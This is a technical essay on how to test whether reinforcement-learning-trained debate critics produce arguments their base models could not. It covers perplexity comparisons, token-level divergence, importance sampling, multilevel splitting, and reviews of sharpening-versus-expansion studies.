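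A refutation can have a low perplexity even when it contains a very improbable step, if the text around that step is predictable. Suppose the base model gives 119 of the 120 tokens a probability of 75 percent and the token "40" a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.49, almost the same as if every token had a probability of two thirds. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a one-in-a-million step raises the perplexity by only 1.4 percent. When the critic quotes a line of Alice's solution, the base model predicts the copied tokens almost perfectly, which lowers the perplexity further without making the argument more likely.

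### Finding the decisive step

The tester can avoid averaging by comparing the two models token by token. The table shows this comparison for a short refutation, with invented probabilities and a few tokens in each row.

| Next piece of the speech | Base model | Trained debater | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula fails | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| at n = | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 0.0002 | 0.70 | 3,500 |
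| , since 40² + 40 + 41 = | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 41² | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the base model a 1 in 69,000 chance of writing this speech and the trained debater an 18 percent chance. Nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of 40. The base model was quite likely to say that the formula fails, and it could do the arithmetic, but it was very unlikely to choose the right number.

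The same run of the model also gives the probabilities of the numbers that the debater did not choose. Suppose the base model gives 41 a probability of 5 percent at that point. Then more than one speech in a hundred would begin "The formula fails at n = 41", which names another valid counterexample. Adding up the probabilities of all the valid values shows roughly how likely the base model is to name any of them at that point. (This is simple only if the model writes a two-digit number as one token.)

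Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, made such comparisons for two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning. One used a cautious recipe called SimpleRL, and the other used DAPO, which allows larger changes. They took each trained model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems and measured how far its next-token probabilities P differed from the base model's probabilities Q at every position. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

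JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

where the sums run over the possible tokens. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2 when they have no tokens in common. It was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. On average it was largest near the start of a solution, where the model chooses its approach, and it rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer.

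They then tested whether these few positions matter. The base model wrote the solutions, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4 percent of the text, raised accuracy from 8 percent to the trained model's 25 percent. In the reverse experiment, 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8 percent. DAPO's larger gain, from 8 to 44 percent, required changing about 280 tokens. Most of the base model's substitutions looked reasonable but made the solution go wrong. In a debate, too, the decisive choice may be an ordinary word near the start, such as the one that commits the critic to looking for a factorisation, and a tester who examines only the number 40 would miss it.

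Most of the tokens that training promoted already ranked high under the base model. At the positions where the two models differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's most likely tokens had a base probability below 0.01. Meng and colleagues conclude that training mainly redistributes probability among existing candidates.

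The finished solution may still be out of reach, because many plausible choices can be very unlikely in combination. If a solution needed 38 particular choices and the base model made each of them 30 percent of the time, it would make all of them about once in 7 × 10¹⁹ attempts. The real probability must be far higher, since many of the 38 changes were probably unnecessary and the base model gets 8 percent right without help. But it depends on how many of the choices a solution needs, which token probabilities alone can't show. The experiment also ran the trained model at every step to decide where to intervene, so the base model received help with the timing as well as the tokens.

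Zhai and colleagues used a coarser version of this method on their search agent. They scored 200 of the trained model's successful attempts under the base model, leaving out the retrieved documents because neither model had written them. The perplexity was 2.07 on search queries and 3.08 on reasoning, so they concluded that what was new was how the trained model reasoned about what it found. But queries mostly repeat names from the question or from earlier results, which makes them easy to predict. Scoring the base model's own successful attempts the same way would show whether the gap existed before training.

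They also point out that perplexity measures novelty, not how much a segment contributes to success. When they combined one model's searches with the other's reasoning, switching to the trained model's searches seemed to help slightly more (1.8 points) than switching to its reasoning (1.3 points). Both gains are within the noise of about 4 points, but they don't support the idea that the improvement came from reasoning.

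A tester can also check a suspected decisive step by giving it to the base model as a hint. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related experiment, in which the base model was given the first few tokens of another model's reasoning and finished the rest. The other model was a simplified version of the trained model that kept only a small part of the weight changes. The paper interprets the results as activating reasoning already latent in the base model. In a debate, that interpretation would fail if the first few tokens already contained the discovery, as "The formula fails at n = 40" does.

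### Reasoning that comes before the speech

So far the calculation has ignored private reasoning. If the critic thinks before it speaks, the probability of its speech y is a sum over every chain of reasoning z that could come first:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly writes the probability of an answer as the total probability of all chains of thought that lead to it. Nobody can list all these chains, so the tester has to choose which reasoning to put before the speech. That choice can determine the result, as these invented numbers show.

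| What comes before the speech | Base model's chance of naming n = 40 | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 1 in 1,000,000 | Naming the flaw without thinking |
| The base model's own reasoning | 1 in 20,000 | Finding the flaw and then naming it |
| The trained debater's reasoning | 9 in 10 | Repeating a flaw that the reasoning already names |

The mistake in the last row is the easiest to make, because the saved transcript already contains the trained debater's reasoning just before the speech. If that reasoning includes "40 × 41 + 41 = 41²", the counterexample has already been found, and almost any model could write the speech. The score would be high even if the base model could never have found the counterexample itself. Leaving out the reasoning makes the score too low, because the base model would normally generate its own reasoning before the speech.

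The second row is the relevant one, and the tester can estimate it by sampling chains of reasoning from the base model and averaging the probability of the speech after each. But if only one chain in 20,000 finds the counterexample, a sample of 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing no such chain. The average will then mostly reflect the chance that the model names 40 without having found the counterexample. Importance sampling, which the next section explains, is one way to make the useful chains appear more often.

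Another option is to score the trained debater's reasoning and speech together as one text. This no longer reveals the discovery to the base model, which now has to predict the reasoning too. However, a 5,000-token text with a perplexity of 1.5 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁸⁰, which is useless as an estimate of p₀. The token-by-token comparison still works, and it is most useful on the reasoning, because the debater finds the flaw there.

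To find the right place in a long chain, the tester can borrow an idea from *OPERA* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended tasks. It rewards reasoning that lowers the perplexity of a reference answer. The gain from step j of the reasoning is

log P(y | x, z₁, …, zⱼ) − log P(y | x, z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁)

The tester can calculate this gain for every step, with the refutation as y. If the gain is near zero for forty steps and then jumps when the debater writes "try n + 1 = 41", that step supplied the argument. The tester should then measure how likely the base model was to take that step, given the reasoning before it. Earlier steps also need checking, because they may have made that step more likely without making the refutation more likely.

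### Texts to compare it with

To interpret a perplexity of 2.6, the tester needs to compare it with the base model's perplexity on similar texts, because there is no fixed value above which an argument counts as new. This example, again with invented numbers, uses five kinds of text about the same claim.

| Text scored under the base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The base model's own critiques | 1.6 |
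| The trained debater's refutation | 2.6 |
| The trained debater's failed critiques | 2.5 |
| The refutation, paraphrased by the base model | 1.8 |
| Another model's refutation using n = 40 | 3.0 |

The refutation has higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own critiques do. Most of this gap probably comes from the way the trained debater now writes, because the debater's failed critiques have almost the same perplexity as the refutation. A paraphrase in the base model's own style supports this, since it makes the same argument with much lower perplexity. To produce the paraphrase, the tester shows the base model the refutation and asks it to put the argument in its own words. The tester then removes the original from the prompt before scoring the paraphrase, because the model could otherwise use the original to predict it.

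The other model's refutation was written independently, so it helps separate the argument from one debater's habits. Its overall perplexity is high, as might be expected from an unfamiliar style, but the tester can look at the decisive step in both refutations. If the base model gives "40" a very low probability in each, and in the paraphrase too, then the number itself is unlikely under the base model, regardless of the wording around it.

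The texts should have similar lengths, since the opening of a text is often harder to predict than the rest. They should also come from the same sampling settings, because text sampled at a low temperature tends to have a lower perplexity. Several examples of each kind are necessary because critiques by the same model can vary a lot.

### What perplexity studies have found

Yue and colleagues used perplexity to support their claim that reinforcement learning did not give models new reasoning. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random. For each problem, they sampled 16 responses from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, 16 from a version trained with reinforcement learning, and eight from OpenAI's o1. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own responses. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate the trained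 model's responses.

That conclusion is too strong. The two correct base-model solutions printed in the paper are each about 1,000 tokens long, and at that length even a perplexity of 1.2 means a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. The result shows that the trained model's responses to these problems resemble the base model's more predictable ones, which is what sharpening would produce. But a low average perplexity could hide one improbable step. The two problems were also poorly suited to detecting expansion, because the trained model solved no AIME 2024 problem that this base model had failed.

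The pattern seems to hold more widely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) scored 16 responses to every problem in several benchmarks and found that, as training went on, the model increasingly wrote responses with low perplexity under the base model. The base model's own solutions, whether right or wrong, became less likely under the trained model. This is good evidence that training narrows what a model usually writes, but a rare new argument could still appear among the responses without changing the overall distribution much.

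High perplexity is weak evidence of a discovery unless someone checks the content. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a training method meant to encourage exploration, based on the hypothesis that new kinds of reasoning will show up as outliers with high perplexity under the base model. On two AIME geometry problems, with 64 responses per model, its method produced more such outliers than standard training. But the analysis scored all the responses, and a confused or rambling solution can also be an outlier.

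It also matters which model does the scoring. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) examines whether the reasoning of trained models is novel, but it scores each response under the model that wrote it. This measures how concentrated each model's output is. A trained model's argument could have a perplexity close to 1 under that model even if its base model would never make the argument.

Wu and colleagues compared their base model with ProRL, the version trained with reinforcement learning. They grouped problems by which of the two could solve them, and measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. This avoided judging the base model or ProRL by its own writing. These are the perplexities for OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

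| Solved by | R1's solution: base | R1's solution: trained | Claude's solution: base | Claude's solution: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Trained model only | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| Neither | 1.62 | 1.94 | 5.98 | 9.55 |

Training raised the model's perplexity on the outside solutions, except on the problems that only the trained model solved, where perplexity fell. This suggests that perplexity on an outside solution carries some information about whether a model can solve the problem. Wu and colleagues focus on the increases and take them as evidence that training narrowed the model's range, though they acknowledge that differences in format contribute.

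They also argue that because the drop in the middle row is modest, the newly solved problems came from solutions that were already in the base model's long tail. But a modest change per token compounds over a whole solution. For a text of 1,000 tokens, going from 1.65 to 1.38 multiplies the total probability by more than 10⁷⁷. Much of that increase may reflect style, so it doesn't establish expansion either. The row also covers very few problems, since their main trained model gained only three on this benchmark. And because the solutions came from other models, the scores don't measure how likely the trained model's own solutions would have been under the base model.

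*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to the test that debate needs, because its researchers scored solutions to problems that the base model had failed. The paper's training method gives extra weight to problems that the model rarely solves. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way, drew 4,096 samples for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and found three problems that only their model had solved. They scored the trained model's 15 correct responses to those problems under the base model, along with 15 of the base model's own incorrect responses as a control. The correct responses had much higher perplexity than the control, and they also had high perplexity under a model trained with more conventional reinforcement learning. The researchers say this suggests capabilities beyond those of the base model.

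The result is consistent with expansion, and nothing like it appears in the two problems that Yue and colleagues examined. But the control differs from the correct responses in two ways, since a different model wrote it and its answers are wrong. A model usually has lower perplexity on its own writing than on another model's, so the gap might be there even if the new responses contained no new ideas. Scoring the trained model's incorrect responses to the same three problems would keep the author the same. Scoring its correct responses to problems that both models solve would show how much perplexity its style adds when the solution is known to be within the base model's reach.

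The 15 correct responses also need to be read to check their reasoning. They came from 12,288 attempts, in which uniform random guessing would have produced about 12 correct answers. Models don't guess uniformly, and the base model got none right in the same number of attempts, but a correct answer at this rate is still weak evidence of correct reasoning. If some of the 15 reached the answer by luck, their high perplexity might only mean that the reasoning was strange. For the responses with sound reasoning, comparing the two models' probabilities token by token would show whether the base model assigned low probability to a key idea or to the trained model's writing style.

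## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Suppose 8,192 critiques by the base model contain no refutation that uses n = 40. The zero-hit bound puts p₀ below about one in 2,700. Scoring the trained debater's 120-token speech under the base model gives a lower bound of 7 × 10⁻²². The true value could lie anywhere between these bounds, which are more than 17 powers of ten apart.

The tester wants the probability of the whole argument group A, which is a sum over every text in it:

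p₀ = Σ P_base(y), for all y in A

There are too many such texts to list, and the base model almost never writes one. Engineers have the same difficulty when they estimate how often a reliable structure will fail, and statisticians have developed several methods for it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the problem for language models. Later studies consider longer texts, but not debate.

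### Importance sampling from the trained debater

The trained debater makes the refutation often, so it can supply the examples that the base model doesn't. Importance sampling then corrects for how much more often the debater writes each one. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by the debater's probability for the same text gives

p₀ = Σ P_trained(y) × P_base(y) / P_trained(y), for all y in A

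This is an average over the debater's outputs, with non-matching outputs counted as zero. The tester can therefore sample n outputs from the debater and calculate

p₀ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ mᵢwᵢ, with wᵢ = P_base(yᵢ) / P_trained(yᵢ)

where mᵢ is 1 if the matcher accepts output i and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio wᵢ is the output's weight.

Suppose the base model has only two ways of wording the refutation. It writes "take n = 40" once in 100,000 attempts and "take one less than 41" four times in 100,000, so p₀ is one in 20,000. The trained debater uses the first wording in 50 percent of its outputs and the second in 10 percent. Dividing the base model's probability for each wording by the debater's gives weights of 0.00002 and 0.0004. In 1,000 of the debater's outputs, the weights of the refutations add up to about 500 × 0.00002 + 100 × 0.0004 = 0.05. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00005, which equals p₀. A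 thousand samples from the base model would most likely have contained no refutation.

If the debater reasons privately, each output y must include both the reasoning and the speech, and the tester scores them together under both models. The tester then doesn't have to list every chain of reasoning that could lead to the speech, because each sampled output includes its own chain.

With a good source of samples, this method can estimate very small probabilities. The probability that a fair coin gives at least 90 heads in 100 tosses is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Simulating 1,000 sets of 100 tosses with a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and weighting each set, gives an estimate with a standard error of about 7 percent of its value. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) uses the same example but gives the probability as about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which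 can't be right because even 100 heads in a row has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

### Why the estimates tend to be too low

The formula is correct only if the debater gives a positive probability to every refutation the base model could write. Softmax guarantees this, but a top-p cut-off can set some of those probabilities to zero, so the tester should sample the debater without one.

A positive probability may still be too small to help. Suppose training had almost eliminated the "one less than 41" wording, and the debater now writes it once in 10,000 outputs. Its weight is then 0.4. There is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 outputs don't include it, and the estimate is then about 0.00001, a fifth of the true value. If it appears once, the estimate is about 0.00041, roughly eight times the true value. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once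 will probably get the low figure. In a debate test, underestimating p₀ is the more misleading error because it makes sharpening look like expansion.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove exactly when the estimate converges on the true value as events get rarer. For nearly all refutations that the base model might write, the sample size n has to be much larger than the refutation's share of the base model's refutations divided by its probability under the debater. Here "one less than 41" accounts for 80 percent of the base model's refutations and has a probability of 0.0001 under the debater, so the ratio is 0.8/0.0001 = 8,000, and a sample of 1,000 is too small. When the debater still used that wording in 10 percent of its outputs, the ratio was 8.

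### Long outputs

The weight of an output is the product of the ratios at all its tokens, so small differences between the models accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a variance of 0.05, so the two models typically differ by about 25 percent on a token. Over T tokens the variances add up to s² = 0.05T, and the weights are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). A few outputs then carry almost all the weight.

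The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n × exp(−s²)

For a 120-token speech, s² is 6, so 10,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 25, even if they all contain the refutation. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, s² is 100, and the samples are practically useless.

This measure can be too pessimistic because it depends heavily on the largest weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample size needed is often closer to exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is the average logarithm of the number in Beh and colleagues' condition, taken over the base model's own refutations. For log-normal weights, D is s²/2. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that exp(D) is never larger than the requirement based on variance and can be far smaller.

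| Tokens in the output | s² | Samples per effective sample, exp(s²) | Critical sample size, exp(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6 | 400 | 20 |
| 300 | 15 | 3.3 million | 1,800 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10²¹ |

With far fewer than exp(D) samples, the estimate will usually be lower than the true probability. So estimation may be feasible for a short speech without private reasoning, but by either measure it is infeasible for a long chain of reasoning.

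Real models may differ less than this. Meng and colleagues found almost no difference at more than 98 percent of positions after a cautious form of reinforcement learning. For 2,000 tokens to degrade the estimate as little as the 120-token speech does, the variance per token would have to be 0.003, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 5 percent. A few hundred outputs are enough to estimate the variance roughly before a full run.

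### Checks and partial remedies

A small estimated standard error is not good evidence that importance sampling has worked, because it is calculated from the weights already drawn, and those look well behaved until a large one turns up. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated standard error will probably fall below it, however different the two distributions are. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, with 1 percent as an example of a suitable limit. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) offers a version of the effective sample size based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

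Neither of these would detect a missing wording. If all 500 matches use the wording "take n = 40" and have equal weights, the largest accounts for only 0.2 percent of the matches' total, but the estimate is still five times too low. It therefore helps to look for wordings the debater has stopped using. To check the matcher, the base model wrote refutations with the counterexample in its prompt. The tester can score these under both models without the hint. If they are much less likely under the debater than its own refutations are, the estimate has probably missed part of the argument group.

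The weights of all the debater's outputs, matching or not, should also average about 1, because the base model's probabilities add up to 1. An average of 0.02 would mean the sample missed most of what the base model writes.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to limit how much the weights vary. In the first, the altered model writes the beginning and the original model writes the rest, so only the beginning affects the weight. If the debater wrote the first 40 tokens of a critique, s² would fall to 2, and 10,000 samples would give an effective sample size of about 1,350. This method suits refutations whose decisive choice comes early. The second method blends the two models' probabilities at every token.

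A related option is to sample some whole outputs from the base model. If these make up a tenth of the sample, and the weights account for the mixture, no weight can exceed 10. This limit prevents extreme overestimates, but it doesn't help find refutations that neither model samples.

The samples can come from a model other than the finished debater. An earlier checkpoint may make the refutation less often but stay closer to the base model. Another candidate is the base model with a hint in its prompt, since it already writes in the right style. However, its private reasoning may refer to the hint, which the base model would be very unlikely to do without one.

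Angell and colleagues' experiment is the closest to what a debate test needs. They estimated how often five instruction-tuned models comply with harmful requests. For each model, they altered the internal activations to make a copy that was less likely to refuse, sampled whole replies from the copy, and weighted them to correct for the change. On 313 requests, the estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

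The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 samples contained no harmful reply, so it provides little evidence about probabilities much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request, which their experiment could not confirm. They give a formula for models that reason before answering but did not test it. Debate training may also change a model much more than their alterations did.

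### Splitting a rare argument into likelier steps

Another approach samples only from the base model but divides the refutation into stages. The probability of completing the refutation is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, given that it passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Chance of passing it | Passes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Decides that the formula fails | 30% | 300 |
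| Looks for a value that makes it factor | 1% | 10 |
| Arrives at n = 40 | 2% | 20 |
| Completes the argument correctly | 50% | 500 |

The tester starts 1,000 critiques and stops each one that passes the first stage. The tester then copies these to make a new group of 1,000, and the base model continues each copy with fresh random choices. Repeating this at each stage takes 4,000 partial critiques. Multiplying the fractions that pass each stage gives an estimated refutation probability of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. At that rate, 4,000 complete critiques would have an 89 percent chance of containing no refutation.

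This differs from giving the base model a handwritten first step because the base model wrote the surviving openings itself, and the calculation includes how rarely it wrote them. However, the stages must cover every route to the refutation. A critic that finds 40 by trying random numbers never looks for a factorisation, so the product in the table omits that route. Also, if the ten survivors of the hardest stage all began in similar ways, copying them a hundred times adds little new information.

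Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces the fixed stages with a numerical score. In each round it keeps the highest-scoring samples, copies them, and raises the threshold. But a matcher returns only yes or no. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, say that yes-or-no properties need a substitute score that changes smoothly and correlates well with the property. For a refutation, the tester could use the likelihood of the target speech if the reasoning stopped at that point. If this score stays flat until the critic suddenly finds the answer, the procedure will discard promising reasoning along with the rest, and the estimate will usually be too low.

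Dorman and colleagues tested a related method on TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters trained on children's stories. They repeatedly cut a 100-token story at some point, generated a new ending, and accepted or rejected it with a bias towards unusual text. They increased the bias in steps, then combined the samples and corrected for the bias. They used this to estimate the probability of stories that were very hard to read and of stories to which the model assigned very high or very low probability. With about 400 million tokens, the method reached events orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could measure with the same number of tokens. In the far tails, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

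### Extrapolating from internal activations

The methods described so far need to find examples of the rare event. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't. They estimated how often a model that always outputs its most likely next token would produce a chosen target token on random prompts. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt. The targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples per setting. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model.

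Quadratic logit decomposition, their main method of this kind, takes each prompt's activation vector from just before the model computes its logits and splits it into a part along a direction that favors the target token and a remainder. Pairing every such part with every remainder turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent.

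Two forms of importance sampling, which searched for prompts that trigger the target, gave better estimates than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because a search can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a particular output under a secure hash function, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate if one treats the outputs as random.

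Their comparison adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the known answers, which a tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated it without that adjustment. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering prompt and returned zero, while quadratic logit decomposition overestimated the probability. They also added a splitting method that fits a distribution to the model's activations, scores each point by the target's logit minus the highest competing logit, and raises the required score in steps.

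Their method was less biased but more erratic. Among the methods compared, the spread of errors across targets ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The better method depended on the scoring rule. Splitting did better or tied when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, and quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A tester who worries about wrongly declaring expansion should prefer the second kind of rule. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the reference values themselves rest on about four hits each, but the resulting noise is small compared with the methods' errors.

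None of this carries over directly to a refutation. A single vector determines the next token, but a critique depends on hundreds of random choices, each of which changes the vectors that follow. Parulekar and Liu also warn that the activations their method finds may not correspond to any actual text.

### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities or from pass@k

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst case among many prompts from a small sample of them. They measure the probability p that each prompt produces a given behavior, convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. If the tail has the shape that extreme-value theory often predicts, the score that one prompt in n exceeds follows a straight line:

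ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit the line to those ten points and extend it to larger n. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of all the forecasts were too low.

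Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and looked for a keyword, with an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten. In both cases, the method extrapolates from some prompts to others. In a debate test, it could forecast the highest refutation rate among 90,000 similar claims, or among 90,000 phrasings of the critic's instructions, but it can't estimate p₀ for one claim under one prompt.

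Extending a pass@k curve has a similar limit. For a single refutation, the curve depends only on p, and with no hits the estimated curve stays at zero whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹². Across a benchmark, the average curve may rise smoothly enough to extend, because some problems get their first success at each larger budget. But if 30 of 100 refutations remain unseen after 1,000 attempts, the curve so far would look much the same whether all 30 would appear within the next million attempts or never appear in practice. Even a correct forecast of the average wouldn't identify which of the 30 the base model will produce.

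### What a debate test would have to validate

The methods tested on the smallest probabilities estimated them for single tokens, while those tested on longer texts were mostly applied to more frequent events or to a very small model.

| Study | Models | Event | What the test could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five instruction-tuned models | Harmful property of a whole reply | Down to about 10⁻⁴ |
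| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Readability or likelihood of a 100-token story | Down to about 10⁻⁶ |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | One to four layers | A single token | Down to 10⁻⁹ |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude models | Mostly one fixed sentence | Highest value among up to 90,000 prompts |

Only the studies in the top two rows estimated how often a model, given a fixed prompt, writes multi-sentence text with some property. Neither required the text to contain a valid argument.

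A tester should therefore start with refutations whose rates are already known. If the base model makes one about once in 5,000 attempts, 100,000 samples will contain about 20 examples, enough to measure the rate to within a factor of two. At one cent per critique this costs $1,000. The tester can then see whether 1,000 weighted outputs from the debater give the same answer, and repeat the comparison for refutations of different lengths, with and without private reasoning. (Where plain sampling already works, it may be the better choice anyway. Beh and colleagues find signs that it can converge faster.)

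Testing the estimator on smaller probabilities requires a case where the true probability can be calculated without sampling. One way is to pair two unrelated claims, each of which the base model refutes once in 1,000 attempts. If it critiques them separately, both critiques will succeed one time in a million. An estimator that multiplies the importance weights of the debater's two critiques should recover that figure. This tests how well the method works for longer outputs and smaller probabilities, but it can't reveal wordings that are missing from both the samples and the known examples.

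The matcher needs a stricter check here than in ordinary sampling. Suppose p₀ is one in a million, and the matcher wrongly accepts one of the debater's 10,000 outputs. If that output is an ordinary critique that both models write equally often, its weight is 1, and it alone raises the estimate to about one in 10,000. A person should therefore read the highest-weight matches before anyone relies on the estimate.

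## What these tests have found in models trained by reinforcement learning

When a base model and its trained version each get one attempt per problem, the trained one nearly always solves more. Researchers disagree about what happens when both get hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the base model catches up, training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. If the trained model still solves problems that the base model doesn't, training expanded what the model can solve within that many attempts. Researchers have found both results, mostly for mathematics, code and puzzles. Most studies compare the models' coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

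### Where the base model catches up

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their trained versions on every benchmark tested, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts per question. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percent at 128 attempts per question. Even a trained model that began nearly 30 percent ahead of its base model eventually lost the lead. As training went on, accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

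Wu and colleagues allowed more attempts per problem: 4,096 or 8,192 on mathematics, up to 16,384 on the Reasoning Gym puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 on everything else. Their tests covered 3,404 problems from 11 benchmarks. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Chance can't explain a split that uneven. Larger models lost less. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 problems and lost 23. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that unfavorable would occur about one time in six.

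The base model may have solved some of the lost problems only by guessing. On AIME, 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. With that many attempts, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024 and a ProRL model solved 25. Training also reduced the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how varied they were, from 2.15 to 1.24 on this test. A model that keeps giving the same few wrong answers is less likely to hit the right one by luck. But guessing probably can't explain the whole pattern, because 113 of the 175 losses were outside mathematics. Yue and colleagues also saw base models overtake trained ones on code, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

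In September 2026, Du and colleagues reported that a base model could already solve every problem that training seemed to have fixed. They took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and the base model solved all of them when sampled 64 times on each. However, the problems were counted as wrong before training based on greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token and so gives only one answer. When sampled, the base model got these problems right 23.5 percent of the time on average, and 16 samples were enough to solve 91 percent of them. The result is a good reason not to treat one changed answer as a new ability, but problems this easy for the base model were unlikely to reveal any expansion in what it could solve.

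### Where training reached further

The largest gain was on Manufactoria, a programming puzzle adapted from a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the colored tapes they carry. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen either before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colors. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If the puzzles are about equally hard, those 12,800 failures imply a success rate below one in 4,300.

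Training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases a program passed. Partial scores rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 percent of programs fully correct. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for roughly 450 more steps before rising sharply, and the final model solved the whole test set.

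In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning. One rule of the grammar might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model first learned to apply one rule at a time. It then had to shorten a long string to a single target symbol, using at most 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time fits within that limit on the easiest of five levels, but exceeds it by one step on the second level and by one more step on each level after that.

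With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems on the first level, three on the second, one on the third and none on the last two. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such hard problems reliably within 16 attempts, even though training had included only the first three levels. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, they could see that the model had learned to do this by merging steps, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a" instead of going through "bc". These merged steps were valid and had never appeared as single steps in its earlier training.

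The hardest levels are hard only because of the length limit. With more room, the base model might have solved them one rule at a time, and the same training would then count as sharpening. The result is still relevant to debate because a critic with 150 words may also need to learn to compress an argument it could already make at length. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The trained model reached valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts, but the starting model rarely did so in 1,024.

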